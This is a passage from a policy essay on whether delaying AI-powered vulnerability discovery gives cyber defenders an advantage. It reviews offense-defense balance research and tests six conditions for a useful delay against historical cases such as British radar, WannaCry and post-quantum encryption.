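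Finding every flaw may be impossible too. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) describes the supply of flaws in sufficiently complex software as effectively inexhaustible. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 1,000 at random, the attacker has about 900 zero-days, flaws the defender hasn't found. If both sides find twice as many, the attacker has about 1,600. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that the long-run result depends on defenders finding a large majority of the flaws, faster than programmers add new ones.

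Their model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The defender does better if the discoveries overlap. AI tools now produce duplicate reports for Linux, which makes an embargo harder to keep but also suggests that a defender using the same tools will find more of what attackers are about to find.

The weakest assumption here is that a flaw stops being dangerous once the defender has found it. By November 2026, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and owners then had to install the patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, adds that any result of this kind assumes that companies invest in defence. A hospital that spends nothing on defence does not benefit when the balance shifts in favour of those who spend a lot.

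Moving the balance towards defence may not help at every step. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when offence has a middling one, because they must then arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that do happen are large. If this is right, a delay that only reduced a strong offensive advantage to a middling one could leave states worse off. The paper models states choosing how much to arm, so it has little bearing on criminals and hospitals.

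### How AI may change the answer

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University examines how advancing AI would affect nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. He identifies 44 effects in five groups. The table gives examples from each group.

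| Group | Effects | Could help defenders | Could help attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digital ecosystem | 11 | Explain complicated systems to the people who run them | Add more code to protect, including AI components that attackers can deceive |
| Hardening systems | 10 | Find flaws, test patches and apply standard security settings | Exploit more flaws that are hard to patch, such as those in hardware |
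| Tactics during an attack | 8 | Investigate more alerts | Launch more attacks at once |
| Incentives and opportunity | 4 | Identify attackers from scattered evidence | Make hacking easier for newcomers |
| Strategic effects | 11 | Push owners to disconnect or harden risky systems | Make it nearly certain that at least one attack succeeds |

Lohn concludes that there is no single answer, and he calls his own assessments preliminary. Counting the effects on each side would not give one, since some are far larger than others and many could go either way. He points out that writing patches has rarely been the slow part. Owners take much longer to install them, because an update can interrupt service or break something else. AI that writes patches faster would therefore hardly change the 60-day average in the patching model, but AI that tests whether an update is safe for a particular hospital's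 systems might shorten it. If it cut the average to 30 days, owners would reach in one month the level of protection that now takes two.

Withers is more worried about computing costs. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so a defender can use it everywhere. The strongest AI models are expensive to run, and they perform better the longer they run. A defender has to pay to cover its whole network, while an attacker can pick one part. If searching all of a company's software with the best model cost $10 million, an attacker could search a hundredth of it for $100,000.

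This is an argument for delay, although Withers does not present it as one. He notes that the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, after a year the company's search would cost $1 million and the attacker's $10,000, but the attacker could already afford the search. The saving helps the defender only if attackers are still using the old model by then. If they have a stronger one, the defender must again pay the highest price for full coverage.

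His other two concerns are that AI could carry out an attack from start to finish, and that attackers care less than defenders if their AI makes mistakes. Sophisticated operations have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which gave defenders some delay without anyone having to arrange it. In September 2025 Withers called an AI that could do all of this work speculative. It looks much less speculative after the AISI tests of December 2026, in which models broke into a hardened practice network without a human operator. He says he gives more space to the dangers than to the benefits because a shift towards attackers would matter so much, not because the evidence for such a shift is stronger. Among the benefits, he lists AI's ability to watch a whole network at once and defenders' freedom to share data with one another, which attackers working in secret often lack.

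*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models what an extra unit of AI investment achieves for each side. The defender can start with the advantage, but attackers' AI also degrades the defender's AI, so each extra unit of the attacker's investment achieves more as the defender invests more. The early part of a delay may again be worth more than the later part. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a breach depends heavily on how fast defenders detect an intruder relative to how fast the intruder gets past each defence, especially where there are few defences. Defenders can slow the intruder by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions, and a small organisation can do some of this without waiting for anyone to restrict an AI model.

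### Six conditions and the cases

Each part of the models corresponds to something that has to be true of a real delay:

1. A defence exists, or exposure cannot fall at all.
2. Defenders can finish it, meaning that they can install it widely enough, soon enough, to matter.
3. Defenders learn of the threat first, so that the work starts before the attack.
4. Attackers gain little from the wait.
5. The defence is costly to get round. Attackers who can cancel it for less than it cost will do so if they have the money.
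6. Someone pays and is responsible, which keeps down the share who never install the defence.

The table applies them to the cases. The entries are judgements made with hindsight, and several are arguable.

| Case | A defence exists | It can be finished | Defenders learn first | Attackers gain little from the wait | Costly to get round | Someone pays and is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
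| British air defence | From 1935 | Just | Yes | In the air, mostly | Yes | Yes |
| American shelters | Against fallout | Never built | Partly | No | Fallout shelters only | No |
| Smallpox vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No, another pathogen would do | Yes, with lapses |
| Bundibugyo vaccine | Candidates only | Not in time | No | No attacker | No attacker | Partly |
| Meltdown | Yes | Mostly | As far as anyone knows | As far as anyone knows | Yes | Yes |
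| WannaCry | Yes | Yes | Yes, by two months | No, the tool leaked | Yes | No |
| Quantum computers | Yes | In doubt | Yes | No, they can record data | Probably | Partly |
| Undisclosed encryption weaknesses | Yes | Not for years | Apparently | Unknown | Probably | Partly |
| Project Glasswing | For each flaw found | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | At large firms |

British air defence, the clearest success, comes closest to meeting all six conditions, while the American shelters meet almost none. WannaCry is the most useful case for anyone planning a delay, because the hospitals had eight weeks to install an existing patch and still failed, as nobody could make sure they did it. But nine cases can't prove that any condition is necessary, and most of the conditions have at least one case that doesn't fit.

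When Baldwin spoke in 1932, Britain had no defence against bombers, and nobody could have named one. The delay still helped, because three years later the Air Ministry looked for a defence and found radar. Delay can therefore help even when no defence is known yet, as long as one is possible. The chance of finding one depends on the field. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had designed. It adds that a head start is worth little when the technology is near its performance ceiling, because the leader's tools are then no better than those of the actors who catch up.

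How much a partly finished defence helps depends on how it protects people. A half-finished patching campaign still helps against a worm, but DNA screening, or patching against a spy who needs only one way in, does little until it is almost complete. A delay that ends when one of these defences is 80 percent complete may have helped very little, so it would be better to choose a smaller area and cover all of it.

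Being able to act on news of a coming attack before attackers can helps defenders more than hearing the news first. Attackers and defenders learned of Shor's algorithm at the same time, but defenders have had decades to prepare because only the attack requires a quantum computer more powerful than any yet built.

In several cases, defenders were right to want a delay even though attackers also used it, because a delay only has to help defenders more than it helps attackers. Germany rearmed after Munich, for example. Spies can collect encrypted traffic while its owners replace the encryption, but the new encryption still protects later messages.

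The cost of getting round a defence is decisive between rivals of similar wealth, like the United States and the Soviet Union, but it matters less when the attacker is poor. A state with a thousand times the attacker's budget can easily spend $2 to make the attacker spend $1. An attacker can sidestep smallpox vaccine by switching pathogens, but the vaccine still removes what may be the most dangerous option. That makes it worth buying, though it is worth less than one might expect from the number of doses.

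The responsible party does not have to be a government, since a handful of companies moved most web browsing to post-quantum encryption without anyone being in charge. But having an agency and a budget is not always enough. The managers of the smallpox stockpile were responsible for smallpox but not mpox, and for mpox the effect was much the same as if nobody had been responsible.

### How delay backfires

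Complacency can cancel the benefit of a delay. Suppose that owners expect an attack in 60 days and install the fix at the usual pace, so that 37 percent are still exposed when it comes. If a delay gives them 120 days instead and they work at half the speed, 37 percent will again be exposed, and if attackers have improved in the meantime, the delay will have made things worse. Each renewal of Britain's ten-year assumption put off rearmament in much the same way.

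The evidence for complacency is mixed, though. The American shelter programme alarmed the public instead of reassuring it, and Google and Cloudflare set themselves earlier deadlines than the official ones. Complacency seems to be a danger mainly where the delay has no fixed end, or where the people who must do the work don't suffer if they are late. A firm date helps with both, if whoever set it doesn't keep moving it.

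A secret delay becomes hoarding when no one uses the time to protect people. While the NSA kept EternalBlue to itself, exposure in the patching model stayed at 100 percent and the cumulative risk of theft grew. The Meltdown embargo was also secret, but engineers used it to build the fixes. Outsiders can rarely check how the time is being used while the secret lasts, but a holder has less room to hoard if it must set a disclosure date and show an independent body what it has done by then.

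Attackers who hold secret flaws also face what Lohn describes as pressure to use a capability or lose it. An attacker who expects AI to find those flaws soon has a reason to use them now, so a large and well-publicised campaign to fix software could bring some attacks forward. Jervis's question about the value of striking first applies here as much as it does to armies or to evacuating cities in a crisis. Lohn notes that the pressure would ease if AI also made new flaws so easy to find that losing one no longer mattered.

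Finally, defenders may use the time to prepare for the wrong threat. The city shelters proposed in 1951, the older smallpox vaccine in the mpox outbreak and the encryption method SIKE all suited a different threat from the one that emerged. A longer delay gives defenders more time to prepare, but it also gives the threat more time to change after they have settled on a design.

Defenders who wait to see what the threat looks like start the design work too late. Defenders did better when they began with measures that would help against several threats. Fallout shelters, the Observer Corps and hybrid encryption all stayed useful when the threat or the technology changed. Some of these measures take more resources than a single purpose-built defence would, and a defender who knows exactly what is coming has no reason to spend the extra. Drupal's site owners were close to that position, since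 they knew at least the date and the software.
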